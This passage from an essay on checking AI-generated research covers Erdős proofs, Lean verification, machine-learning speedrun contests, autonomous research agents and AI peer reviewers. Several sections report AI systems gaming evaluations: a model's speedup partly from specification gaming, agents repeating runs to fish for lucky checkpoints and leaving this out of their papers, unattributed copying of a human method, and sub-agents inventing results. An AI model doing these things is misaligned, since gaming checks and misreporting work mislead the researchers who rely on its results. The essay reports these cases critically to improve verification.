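The best figures on how many AI proofs pass checking come from a Google DeepMind project, described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The project tested Aletheia, a research agent that writes proofs and then checks them in ordinary language, on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Mathematicians graded the answers that passed Aletheia's own check.

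| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia judged possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Answers that appear to be new | 5 |

Of the 200 graded answers, all of which the AI checker had passed, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. The checker still saved a great deal of work, because the team could not have read answers to all 700 problems. Nobody graded the answers it rejected, so we don't know how many of them were correct proofs.

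Another 50 answers correctly proved something other than what Erdős meant to ask. Aletheia had often used the wrong meaning of a technical term, or the problem was so loosely worded that it had a trivial solution. An amateur who checked only whether each proof was correct would have counted 63 successes, though only about one in five of them answered the intended question.

Feng and colleagues divide the remaining 13 into four classes:

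- **Autonomous resolution (2 problems):** Aletheia found what seems to be the first correct solution.
- **Partial solution (3):** it was apparently the first to solve one part of a problem that has several.
- **Independent rediscovery (3):** it found a correct solution, and people then found an earlier one in the literature.
- **Literature identification (5):** it pointed to a published solution that the website's editors had missed.

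The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts searched the literature. Searching the literature and checking what each problem meant took longer than checking the proofs. The earlier solutions were often in unlikely places. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

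Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's logs to check that it had not copied the earlier solutions. The model could still have absorbed them in training, which the logs would not show. The team calls this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They judged that none of the five new answers was worth a research paper on its own.

### A question Erdős did not mean to ask

Problem 75 shows how a careful proof can fail to answer the intended question. The problem is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some pairs. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An independent set is a group of points with no lines between them.

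The problem on the website was to find a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity. The graph also had to meet a second condition. For every positive ε, once n was large enough, any n of its points had to include more than n^(1−ε) points with no lines between them (an independent set).

Aletheia answered that such a graph exists.

1. It began with a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020, which provides a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which only enormous finite parts need many colours. In the version that Aletheia chose, a part that needs k colours (for k of at least 3) has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points.
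2. It follows that a part with n points needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3 colours. For 65,536 points, this is 4 + 3 = 7.
3. Points of the same colour form an independent set. With seven colours, the most common one covers at least a seventh of the 65,536 points, or 9,363.
4. In general, the independent set has at least n / (log₂(log₂ n) + 3) points. The divisor grows so slowly that this eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for any ε.

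Each step is correct, but Erdős wanted a graph that also has only ℵ₁ points, and the argument does not limit the number of points. He included this condition in a 1982 paper but left it out of a 1995 one, and the website accurately copied the later version. Checking every line of the proof would not have revealed the omission, and the team learned of it only when it consulted outside experts.

Another of the team's models worked on a stronger version of the problem, and its proof did contain an invalid step. People repaired the proof by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute. A proof assistant would have rejected the invalid step, but it would not have detected the missing condition on the number of points.

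### What Lean checks

Lean checks every step, but a submission can still mislead a careless reader. For example, it may redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step.

Adamczewski and Bloom guard against such tricks with a program called Comparator, which assumes that the submitter may be trying to cheat. The organisers keep their own copy of the statement. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in isolation and accepts it only if these conditions hold:

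- It proves exactly the organisers' statement.
- Every definition behind that statement is unchanged.
- It uses only Lean's three standard axioms.
- The whole proof passes through Lean's kernel again from the beginning.

Someone still has to check that the organisers' statement means what it should, because it is easy to make small mistakes when translating a problem into Lean. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied symbol by symbol from a paper can mean something else.

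Ordinary words can also make a problem ambiguous. Problem 741 is about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share never settles, however far you count, so mathematicians also use an upper density and a lower one. An AI agent proved part of the problem for the upper density and disproved the same part for the exact density. Lean accepted both results, even though they give opposite answers to what looks like one question. The version for the lower density remains open.

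The remaining expert audit is much smaller than a full review. Adamczewski and Bloom's collection has 68 formal statements of hard Erdős problems. Fifty came from an existing public library, and software translated the other 18, which Bloom read to make sure they matched the original problems. Anyone can now try to prove the statements, and nobody has to repeat Bloom's work when Comparator accepts a proof.

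Contributors will still submit many correct results without a Lean proof. Only a tiny part of research mathematics has been formalised in Lean, so a contributor may first have to formalise standard theorems that the argument relies on, which can take more work than the argument itself. A missing Lean proof is therefore only weak evidence of a mistake.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, whether it matters or whether the author has given proper credit. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-open problems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean proofs that had no unproven steps. Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that within days experts were alleging research misconduct in the work behind the same results. Both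 reports can be true, because a proof can be correct even if the work behind it involved misconduct.

### 722 papers in a day

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in one day, which tested all of this on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The three proofs that OpenAI soon withdrew all failed because of one sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that the other two depended on it. Results produced together that cite one another can fail together, even when each has its own paper.

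Other results in the release carry the same risk. One paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. An error in any of the three would invalidate the argument.

A good formal statement reduces this risk. Another paper in the release, 199 pages long, proves a major new result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the primes are distributed. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues think it is unlikely to mean the wrong thing. A sceptic can check this by reading the nine lines and the definitions behind them. Somebody outside OpenAI has also replicated the Lean check.

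Reviewing formal statements in advance is especially useful when results arrive this quickly. When Adamczewski and Bloom first tested five AI systems on their 68 statements, the best solved 3% and the others none. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and OpenAI's release accounted for many of those. Bloom had settled what each statement should say before anyone had a proof to defend. For the rest of the release, readers have to compare the formal statements with the original problems afterwards.

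### Proofs that few people read

Tao's main complaint about this kind of evidence is that outsiders can't tell how often AI fails. Adamczewski and Bloom quote his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, where he said that "successes are announced and failures are not". He also objected that companies often don't disclose the number of attempts, the cost or how much human experts helped. OpenAI partly addressed these complaints with its October release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems tried. But Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that the company had still not explained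 its procedure, and only ten of the proofs came with their prompts.

Other mathematicians worry more about proofs that nobody reads. On a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, who describes a senior colleague's discovery that OpenAI had solved one of his favourite problems. He thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. David Bessis, a former mathematician who now writes about the subject, argues that Lean could make this worse, because nobody has to understand a proof once software has certified it, and understanding is much of what mathematicians want from a proof.

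In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) makes a more practical case for reading. He expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 results, they would find new uses for them, some of them practical. Problem 1196 is a small example of this. A Lean proof could have shown that Price's answer was correct, but Tao and Lichtman found further uses for the idea only after working out what the model had done.

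People who build formal checks reply that correctness, at least, no longer has to depend on who submits a proof. Blanchard and colleagues say this is why large groups of strangers can work on one theorem, since nobody has to trust anyone else's part. This seems right, and it matters most for amateurs. A professor's unchecked 150-page manuscript might find a reader because of the author's name, while a stranger's probably won't. If both submit Lean proofs of a statement that an expert has already reviewed, their proofs face the same test.

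Machine-checked proofs may also become easier to read. François Charton of the startup AxiomMath told Physics World that software could translate Lean proofs back into sketches and ordinary language. A mistake in such a translation would do less harm than one in an unchecked paper, because it could confuse readers without making the theorem false.

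## Case reports from machine learning and other data-driven fields

Other people can test whether a new way of training a model beats the old one by running the code again, although no formal proof can settle the question. For small models, this can be quicker than following even a short proof. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, one recent record run took 81 seconds on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

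Unfortunately, a rerun can return exactly the reported number even though the claim is false.

### A gain that disappears

Software that trains a neural network sets the starting weights at random and shuffles the data. A number called the seed determines both, so the same model trained with different seeds gets slightly different scores.

Suppose an amateur has an image classifier with about 80% accuracy, and an AI agent suggests a change to it. The agent trains each version once and reports a gain of 0.4 percentage points. The amateur then trains both versions with four more random seeds.

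| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version (% right) | 79.7 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 80.02 |
| New version (% right) | 80.1 | 79.4 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 79.98 |

Each version's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, which is larger than the claimed gain. Over five seeds, the new version scores 0.04 points lower.

Five runs of each version don't prove the change is useless, because noise could hide a real gain of 0.4 points. To detect a gain of that size four times out of five, at a significance level of 1%, the amateur would need slightly more than 30 runs of each version.

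Anyone who reruns the agent's code with seed 1 will get 79.7% and 80.1% again, so the result reproduces even though the gain isn't real. The problem shows up only in a replication with new seeds.

Choosing the best of many runs makes the illusory gain larger. If the agent tries 20 useless changes once each, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true mean, or about 0.9 points here, and the paper may describe only the change that produced it.

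Rerunning with new seeds doesn't catch two other common mistakes, weak baselines and test-set leakage. If the agent spends a week tuning the new method but leaves the old one at its default settings, the new method may win on every seed because of the tuning. Test-set leakage also raises the score on every seed.

### What the speedrun requires

An entry in the NanoGPT speedrun is a program that must train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28. Loss measures how badly the model predicts unfamiliar web text.

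The 81-second run came from three Yale students taking a class on AI infrastructure. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) recounts that they ran dozens of failed experiments before a small change to the model's attention mechanism let them cut 30 training steps. This saved 0.6 seconds, less than 1% of the total.

It is easy to see gains this small where none exist, so the contest has rules about evidence. Entrants may not alter the training or validation data, and they must submit logs from enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss is 3.28 or lower, according to the rules page, *modded nanogpt*. For example, ten runs averaging 3.2785 with a standard deviation of 0.0015 would be enough, because their average is 3.2 standard errors below the target. Four runs with the same average and standard deviation would fail, because their average is only two standard errors below the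 target, which gives a p-value of about 0.07.

The test covers each entry separately, so if an agent tries 100 settings whose true average loss is exactly 3.28, about one should pass by luck. Reviewers can guard against this by doing fresh runs instead of accepting the submitted logs. In the contest's track for optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights, results must clear a statistical noise floor to prevent what the AI company Prime Intellect calls "seed hacking". Prime Intellect set several AI models to work on this task and found that they differed in how they interpreted noisy results, which experiments they chose and how carefully they ran them.

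Timing rules also affect the results. After the organisers changed theirs in early 2025, they timed the current record again and got 2.997 minutes instead of 2.933. The difference of about four seconds is more than six times what the Yale students saved, so comparing entries timed under different rules could easily produce a false record.

Repeated runs also can't show whether a program is faster for a legitimate reason. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar contest with an image classifier. Fable, an Anthropic model, proposed a series of speedups, and the testers ran the resulting program 200 times. An audit of the changes then found that part of the gain came from specification gaming, which means exploiting the wording of a task without achieving its purpose. The 200 runs gave a precise average for the whole program,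 but somebody had to examine the changes to find out how much of the speedup was real.

### Parameter Golf

OpenAI ran a much larger contest, Parameter Golf, in the spring of 2026. Participants had to fit a language model and its training code into 16 megabytes and train it in under ten minutes on eight H100s. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people, the vast majority of whom mentioned using AI coding agents. It doesn't report how many had research training, but the contest is probably the best record so far of what happens when anyone may submit AI-assisted work in machine learning.

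The score is the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a fixed text, and lower is better. Encoding the next piece of text takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of one-half, and two bits if the model gave it one-quarter. OpenAI's baseline scored 1.2244. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), which analysed the contest's public records, reports that the best verified entry submitted before the deadline scored 1.058.

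Under the contest guide *record submissions*, an entrant claiming a record had to beat the leader by 0.005 nats, a unit of prediction error, and supply logs showing p < 0.01. OpenAI reran every entry on the record leaderboard. Training and scoring could each take ten minutes on eight chips, so checking three seeds took up to eight chip-hours. Hundreds of submissions sometimes arrived in a day, and OpenAI built a triage bot to flag some for human review, much as eBird's filters flag unlikely bird sightings.

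### Probabilities that add up to more than one

One entry, with a claimed score of 0.3922, combined a neural network with a table that counted which pieces of text had previously followed the same short sequence of pieces. The table saved space by using the same counters for unrelated sequences.

In a simplified case of the error, the current sequence has occurred ten times and there are four possible next pieces. Each piece has a counter that reads 8, mostly because of other sequences. If the program divides each counter by ten, every piece gets a probability of 0.8, and the four add up to 3.2. Whichever piece comes next, the program appears to have predicted it with 80% confidence and is scored at only 0.32 bits. It should have divided each counter by their total, 32, which gives each piece a probability of 0.25 and a score of two bits.

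Another participant found the mistake by reading the code. AnirudhRahul (2026), in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, corrected the division and reran the entry. It scored 1.5134, while the neural network without the table scored 1.1474. The entry's author replied that he had found the same problem and that the whole gain was an artifact of the shared counters.

More seeds would not have exposed the error, because the same faulty formula scores every run. The score of 0.1003 claimed in *Record* (RoyiRa, 2026) is an average over three seeds, and so is the 0.00000035 on the contest's list of *Pull requests* for 27 March. At the second score, one bit would encode about 2.9 million bytes of text, so a reader can reject that score without finding the bug.

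A smaller error is harder to notice. In *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, leon2k2k2k identified the problem in a cluster of nine entries, including one of his own. OpenAI saw such clusters form when an invalid entry scored unusually well, because other participants' agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. The nine entries shared a mistake, so their similar gains did not count as nine replications.

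The organisers also had to rule on methods that participants had already built on. Maio, a participant, reports in *Return to the Competition* that they retroactively banned a whole family of these counting methods on 27 March, the same day he published an article celebrating his score of 0.9642.

Automated review also made mistakes. Participants built their own tools for checking whether entries followed the rules, and one of these reviewed AnirudhRahul's correction two weeks later. It described the entry as purely neural and recommended accepting it, although the correction was entirely about the counting table and the original author had already abandoned the idea. The tool searched the code for known patterns, and its notice warned that it could miss a method with an unusual name.

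### What 1,430 scores can show

Paudel and Sheshappanavar used the contest to estimate which techniques work. They collected 1,430 usable scores, of which OpenAI had verified only 61, and compared the average score of entries with and without each technique. This comparison favors techniques introduced later, because the baseline includes early entries, which were poor and lacked most of those techniques. GPTQ, a popular compression method, seemed to improve scores by 0.155, but among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, those with GPTQ did slightly worse on average than those without it.

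Only one technique, a form of the counting tables described above, kept a large advantage among strong entries. Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that such tables add something that neural networks lack. They may be right, but the faulty entries are a good reason to doubt it. They excluded 48 scores below 0.9 as suspected leakage, but Maio's banned score of 0.9642 would have passed that filter, and most of the remaining scores came from the entrants themselves. If some entries with counting tables had falsely good scores, the tables would appear to help even if they didn't. Running the strongest entries again with correct scoring, once with the table and once without, would show whether the tables help.

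An error in how entries handled the boundaries between documents was reportedly still distorting scores in the last phase of the contest. A checker who runs the same faulty scoring code as the entrant will get the same wrong score.

### A score that held and an explanation that didn't

ARC Prize, an organisation that runs contests on abstract reasoning, verifies researchers' claims using puzzles that aren't available online. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Researchers can test themselves on a separate, public set.

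In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a brain-inspired design with only 27 million parameters. Sapient reported that it solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI puzzles, and posts about it drew millions of views. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model solved 32% of 100 hidden puzzles in the organisation's own test, at a computing cost of $148.50.

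The nine-point drop could be at least partly due to chance or a difference in difficulty between the two sets. With 100 puzzles, a score near 32% has a standard error of 4.7 points, and nobody had matched the sets for difficulty. ARC Prize considered the drop to be at the high end of normal variation and said that a model fitted to the public puzzles might have fallen to 10% or less.

Because the paper was so popular, ARC Prize went further than a typical contest would and tested why the model worked. It changed one part at a time while keeping the rest fixed, which researchers call an ablation.

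- **The hierarchy:** Sapient credited two linked modules, one slow and one fast. ARC Prize replaced them with an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, of the same size. Without any tuning, it came within about five points.
- **The refinement loop:** The model feeds its answer back into itself to improve it. The paper had said little about this step, but adding a single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points.
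- **The training puzzles:** The model had trained on the worked examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 it would be tested on. Training on those 400 alone still gave 31%, so most of its ability came from learning those particular puzzles.

Sapient's score was therefore roughly right, but its explanation was mostly wrong. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two other ablation studies that also found the hierarchy was not the main cause of the score. One of them, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, led to a much simpler model, and the paper describing it won the top paper award in ARC Prize's 2025 competition. People who had accepted Sapient's explanation would have kept the hierarchy and built on the wrong part.

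Few amateurs will get this much attention. ARC Prize verifies only selected entries, which must be open source, cost less than $10,000 to run and finish within 12 hours.

### How hidden tests wear out

A hidden puzzle resembles a gold-standard item, but it tests one finished model rather than a person. Space Warps could use a volunteer's score on planted lenses to weight that volunteer's later votes. But a good result on a hidden test is no reason to trust an amateur's next model, or the explanation that comes with the current one.

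Gold-standard items can mislead if they are easier than the real task, as the simulated lenses were. Hidden tests also become a little less reliable with each use. Suppose 50 teams submit models that would each solve 30% of a certain type of puzzle in the long run. On a hidden test of 100 puzzles, their scores will vary with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, and if they vary independently, the best will be around 40%. That team will probably announce a ten-point improvement. If everyone sees the scores, the next entrants will copy the winning model and adjust it further to the same 100 puzzles.

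Organisers can slow this down by revealing less. In a benchmark from Bespoke Labs, AI agents may submit as often as they like for 24 hours and see a validation score each time, but they never see their hidden-test score. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the improvement came from fitting the validation questions. ARC Prize expects to replace its hidden set eventually, partly because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to another company's servers.

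### Agents that run the whole project

In these contests the organisers chose the question and the measure of success. Amateurs normally choose both themselves. The closest evidence on such self-directed work comes from tests in which AI agents did entire research projects. None of these tests involved amateurs, and a person directing the agent might catch some of its errors or add new ones.

The research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 chip-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model that has already learned from general text. It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower,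 and the figure fell to 15% when the testers compared scores after similar amounts of training time.

Both models struggled to make progress and began repeating almost identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 wrote while working that these runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). It mentioned them only in passing in its paper, and Sol left them out of its own. The testers knew about the runs because they had the full transcripts. Someone with only the paper and the best checkpoint could have rerun the test, got the same high score and had little reason to suspect a problem.

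The papers also overstated how new their methods were. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without attribution. That method was probably in its training data. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

Others have asked experts to judge the finished papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

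The second paper reports real experiments but draws a conclusion they don't support. The agent was looking for a way to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed there. It had ruled out six approaches within the first 14 hours and never seriously returned to them. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the conclusion "a huge leap". Running the experiments again would only confirm that those particular signals fail.

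The agents were quite honest about their data. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents supplied code meant to reproduce every result. Smaller agents that did parts of the work invented or misreported results five times, but the coordinating agent caught all five. In the other project, an agent overturned its own main claim by giving a rival method the same training budget, as a careful researcher would with a weak baseline. Both original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

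The agents lacked judgement about which data to use and what conclusions the results could support. They relied on hand-picked examples and artificial datasets. When AI reviewers objected, they added caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own answers to the same questions. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways, so the original setup is less likely to have caused the failures. Newer models may do better.

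*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports on four more attempts at autonomous research. The conference Agents4Science 2025 accepted a paper from that work, written by a language model. Such an acceptance is hard to interpret because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Tao raised the same problem in mathematics.

A larger collection gives a rough idea of which problems recur. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, studied reviews of the first 103. Reviews of low-scoring papers contained more complaints about weak baselines, missing related work, thin statistics and too few sensitivity analyses, which test whether a result survives small changes in the method. In later papers, complaints about weak comparisons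 became less common, while complaints about testing on only one task or dataset increased.

These patterns should be treated with caution because an AI service wrote the reviews. Each paper's complaints and score also came from the same review, so it is unsurprising that papers with more complaints scored lower. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the reviews could compound.

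### Economics papers whose code runs

Economics researchers usually can't rerun the events they study, so they try to work out what caused what from one set of records.

David Yanagizawa-Drott's team at the University of Zurich produced the AI-generated economics papers. The researcher who found that many of them lacked robustness checks also told Guangming Daily that only a handful of the topics were worth pursuing. He said most of the papers were at the level of a beginning graduate student and that he would reject them. These are the opinions of one unnamed reader.

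Difference-in-differences is a common way to estimate the effect of a policy. The analyst compares the change in a place that adopted the policy with the change in a place that did not. Suppose a province starts a job-training scheme in 2020, and its employment rate rises from 60% in 2019 to 63% in 2021. Over the same period, the rate in a neighbouring province without the scheme rises from 60% to 61%. The estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points.

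In the two years before the scheme began in 2019, employment rose from 57% to 60% in the first province and from 59% to 60% in its neighbour. The first province's increase was 2 points larger then as well. The method only works if the two places would have followed parallel trends without the scheme, and their earlier trends clearly were not parallel, so the scheme may have had no effect.

Anyone who reruns the code on the same data will get 2 points every time, but the conclusion is still unsupported. An AI-written paper can also include a section headed "parallel trends" that doesn't test the assumption properly, and it would pass a checklist that only requires the heading.

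Reruns are still useful in this field. Zhu Chen, an economist at China Agricultural University, has divided her research process among seven AI agents. After each project, she has the system write out its full code so that a researcher can run it on the original data and check that the results match the report. She told Guangming Daily that this step is indispensable for avoiding AI hallucinations. It should catch an invented coefficient, but it would not catch the problem in the example of the two provinces, where every number is real.

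### One survey, a thousand papers

Formulaic papers are especially easy to produce from public health surveys. The data are often free to download, and each paper can link one exposure, such as a food or a chemical, to one illness. An AI agent can fill in the same template for every combination of exposure and illness.

With 50 exposures and 20 illnesses, there are 1,000 pairs to test. If none of the links were real, about 50 would still pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. Someone could write a paper on each of these, and the code would run correctly on the public data. Each paper would look sound on its own because readers would not see the roughly 950 unreported results.

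A reviewer who knows about the other tests can set a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by 1,000 gives 0.005%, which keeps the chance of even one false link in the whole set to about 5%. Another good check is to test the 50 links on a new group of people. A false link has about a 2.5% chance of appearing again in the same direction, so only one or two of the 50 should reappear.

A misleading association caused by a third factor will also appear in new data. If coffee drinkers in a country smoke more than other people, surveys there will link coffee to lung disease, however many people take part. Advice to give up coffee would be wrong even though the association replicates. To find the mistake, someone has to think of smoking and compare coffee drinkers with people who smoke the same amount but don't drink coffee.

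Laboratory sciences at least have a direct way to test a prediction, although it can be slow. An AI system from Google DeepMind predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classified 380,000 of them as stable. Guangming Daily reports that experiments have confirmed fewer than 0.2%. Most of the others are untested and may still be correct, but checking them requires making the crystals, because running the system again would only produce the same list.

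## Controlled tests of human and AI reviewers

An expert may notice flaws that a rerun can't reveal, such as an untested assumption behind a correct number. To measure how much experts miss, someone has to find or plant the flaws beforehand.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, used flaws they had found earlier. They ran seven one-day events between February and November 2024. Each included two published social science studies with coding errors that the organisers had already found but not made public. They randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams that worked in one of three ways:

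- **Human-only (33 teams):** They could not use AI.
- **AI-assisted (35 teams):** They could use ChatGPT as much as they liked.
- **AI-led (35 teams):** They had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, code or data themselves.

Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few of the published results, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds up.

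| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could affect the study's claim, such as a wrongly constructed variable. AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many of these as human-only teams, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The other differences between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that teams using AI reported more false errors.

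The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old, so the 37% is weak evidence about current models. Brodeur and colleagues considered it a lower bound even for 2024. The result for AI-assisted teams may hold for longer, because it partly reflects how people work with a helper. The assisted teams that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors, if anything, so heavy use alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. This is some evidence against the obvious guess that teams read the code less carefully when a chatbot could summarise it.

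### Papers with planted errors

Experimenters who plant errors in papers can calculate what share a reviewer finds. Recent tests of this kind have mostly used AI reviewers, and the early results were poor. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) altered the reasoning in nearly 150 full papers, and the AI reviewers it tested did badly. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 of these altered papers to compare newer reviewers, which also missed most of the errors. *FLAWS* (2025) had five leading models search for errors that undermined a paper's main claims, with up to ten guesses each.

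| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Found by the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProReviewer* | 115 | One altered finding, result or conclusion per paper | 27% |
| *FLAWS* | 713 pairs of a paper and an error | Errors that undermine a main claim | 39% |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | 24 | Altered equations, false claims, faulty reasoning, flawed experiments | 72% |
| Litvak | 10 | 100 errors in psychology papers, including deleted information | 71% |
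| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics | 15 | 177 errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency | 71% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | 15 | 180 errors of the same kinds | 81% |

The models account for some of the difference. The best reviewer in *ProReviewer* ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, two small models built for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on.

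The models also found substantially more errors when they had detailed instructions, so an amateur who types a one-line request is likely to get a weaker review. When the testers asked only for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 64% of the errors in the machine learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. With 978 lines of instructions, the same models found 81%, 72% and 51%.

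The testers also gave the short and long instructions to Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers. On the astrophysics papers, it wrote 21 scripts to check calculations with the long instructions and none with the short ones. It never downloaded a cited paper. The testers' own system, Skepthical, has to read the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned much of that literature in training.

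None of the last three tests in the table gave the altered papers to human reviewers, so we don't know whether scores of 70% or 80% are better than an expert's. The closest comparison comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues, who had scientists rate individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer.

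That comparison may favor the AI, because each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, while a typical human review contained seven. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans. Most of these errors came from not knowing the conventions of a subfield, losing track of material spread over many files, or treating minor issues as serious. Because every paper had been good enough for these journals to publish, the study provides little evidence of how well either kind of reviewer would spot a fatal flaw in an amateur's paper.

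### Local slips and faulty designs

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, the best system caught flaws in experiments more often than small changes to equations, though one might expect a wrong sign to be easier for an AI reviewer to catch. It found 85% of the experimental flaws, 83% of the false claims, 70% of the reasoning errors and 47% of the equation changes. The experimental flaws included p-hacking (trying different analyses until one looks significant) and reversing cause and effect.

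The figure for equations is probably somewhat too low, because when the testers examined 40 of the planted errors, they considered only 33 clearly valid. Many of the doubtful ones were changes to numbers. The figure for experiments is probably too high as a guide to real papers, because the testers planted each flaw by rewriting a passage, so the bad procedure was described on the page. A researcher who has p-hacked a result rarely writes that down.

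Litvak's test came closer to this situation because he also deleted information. All seven errors that no system found were deletions. He removed the details of one paper's pre-registration (a plan filed before the study) and its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had tried other analyses, but none of the AI reviewers asked.

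A study's design is often faulty because an experiment is missing, as in the AI-written paper whose agent tried only six signals before concluding that no useful one existed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments because it is hard to define a correct answer for them. Its detection rates of 71% and 81% therefore apply to errors that a reader can point to in the text.

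Local errors are easier to catch when a program can recalculate a value. With the long instructions, Claude Code found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. *ProReviewer* reports that its system sometimes identified an error in its working notes but left it out of the final review, so it is worth asking for the complete list of objections too.

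### False alarms

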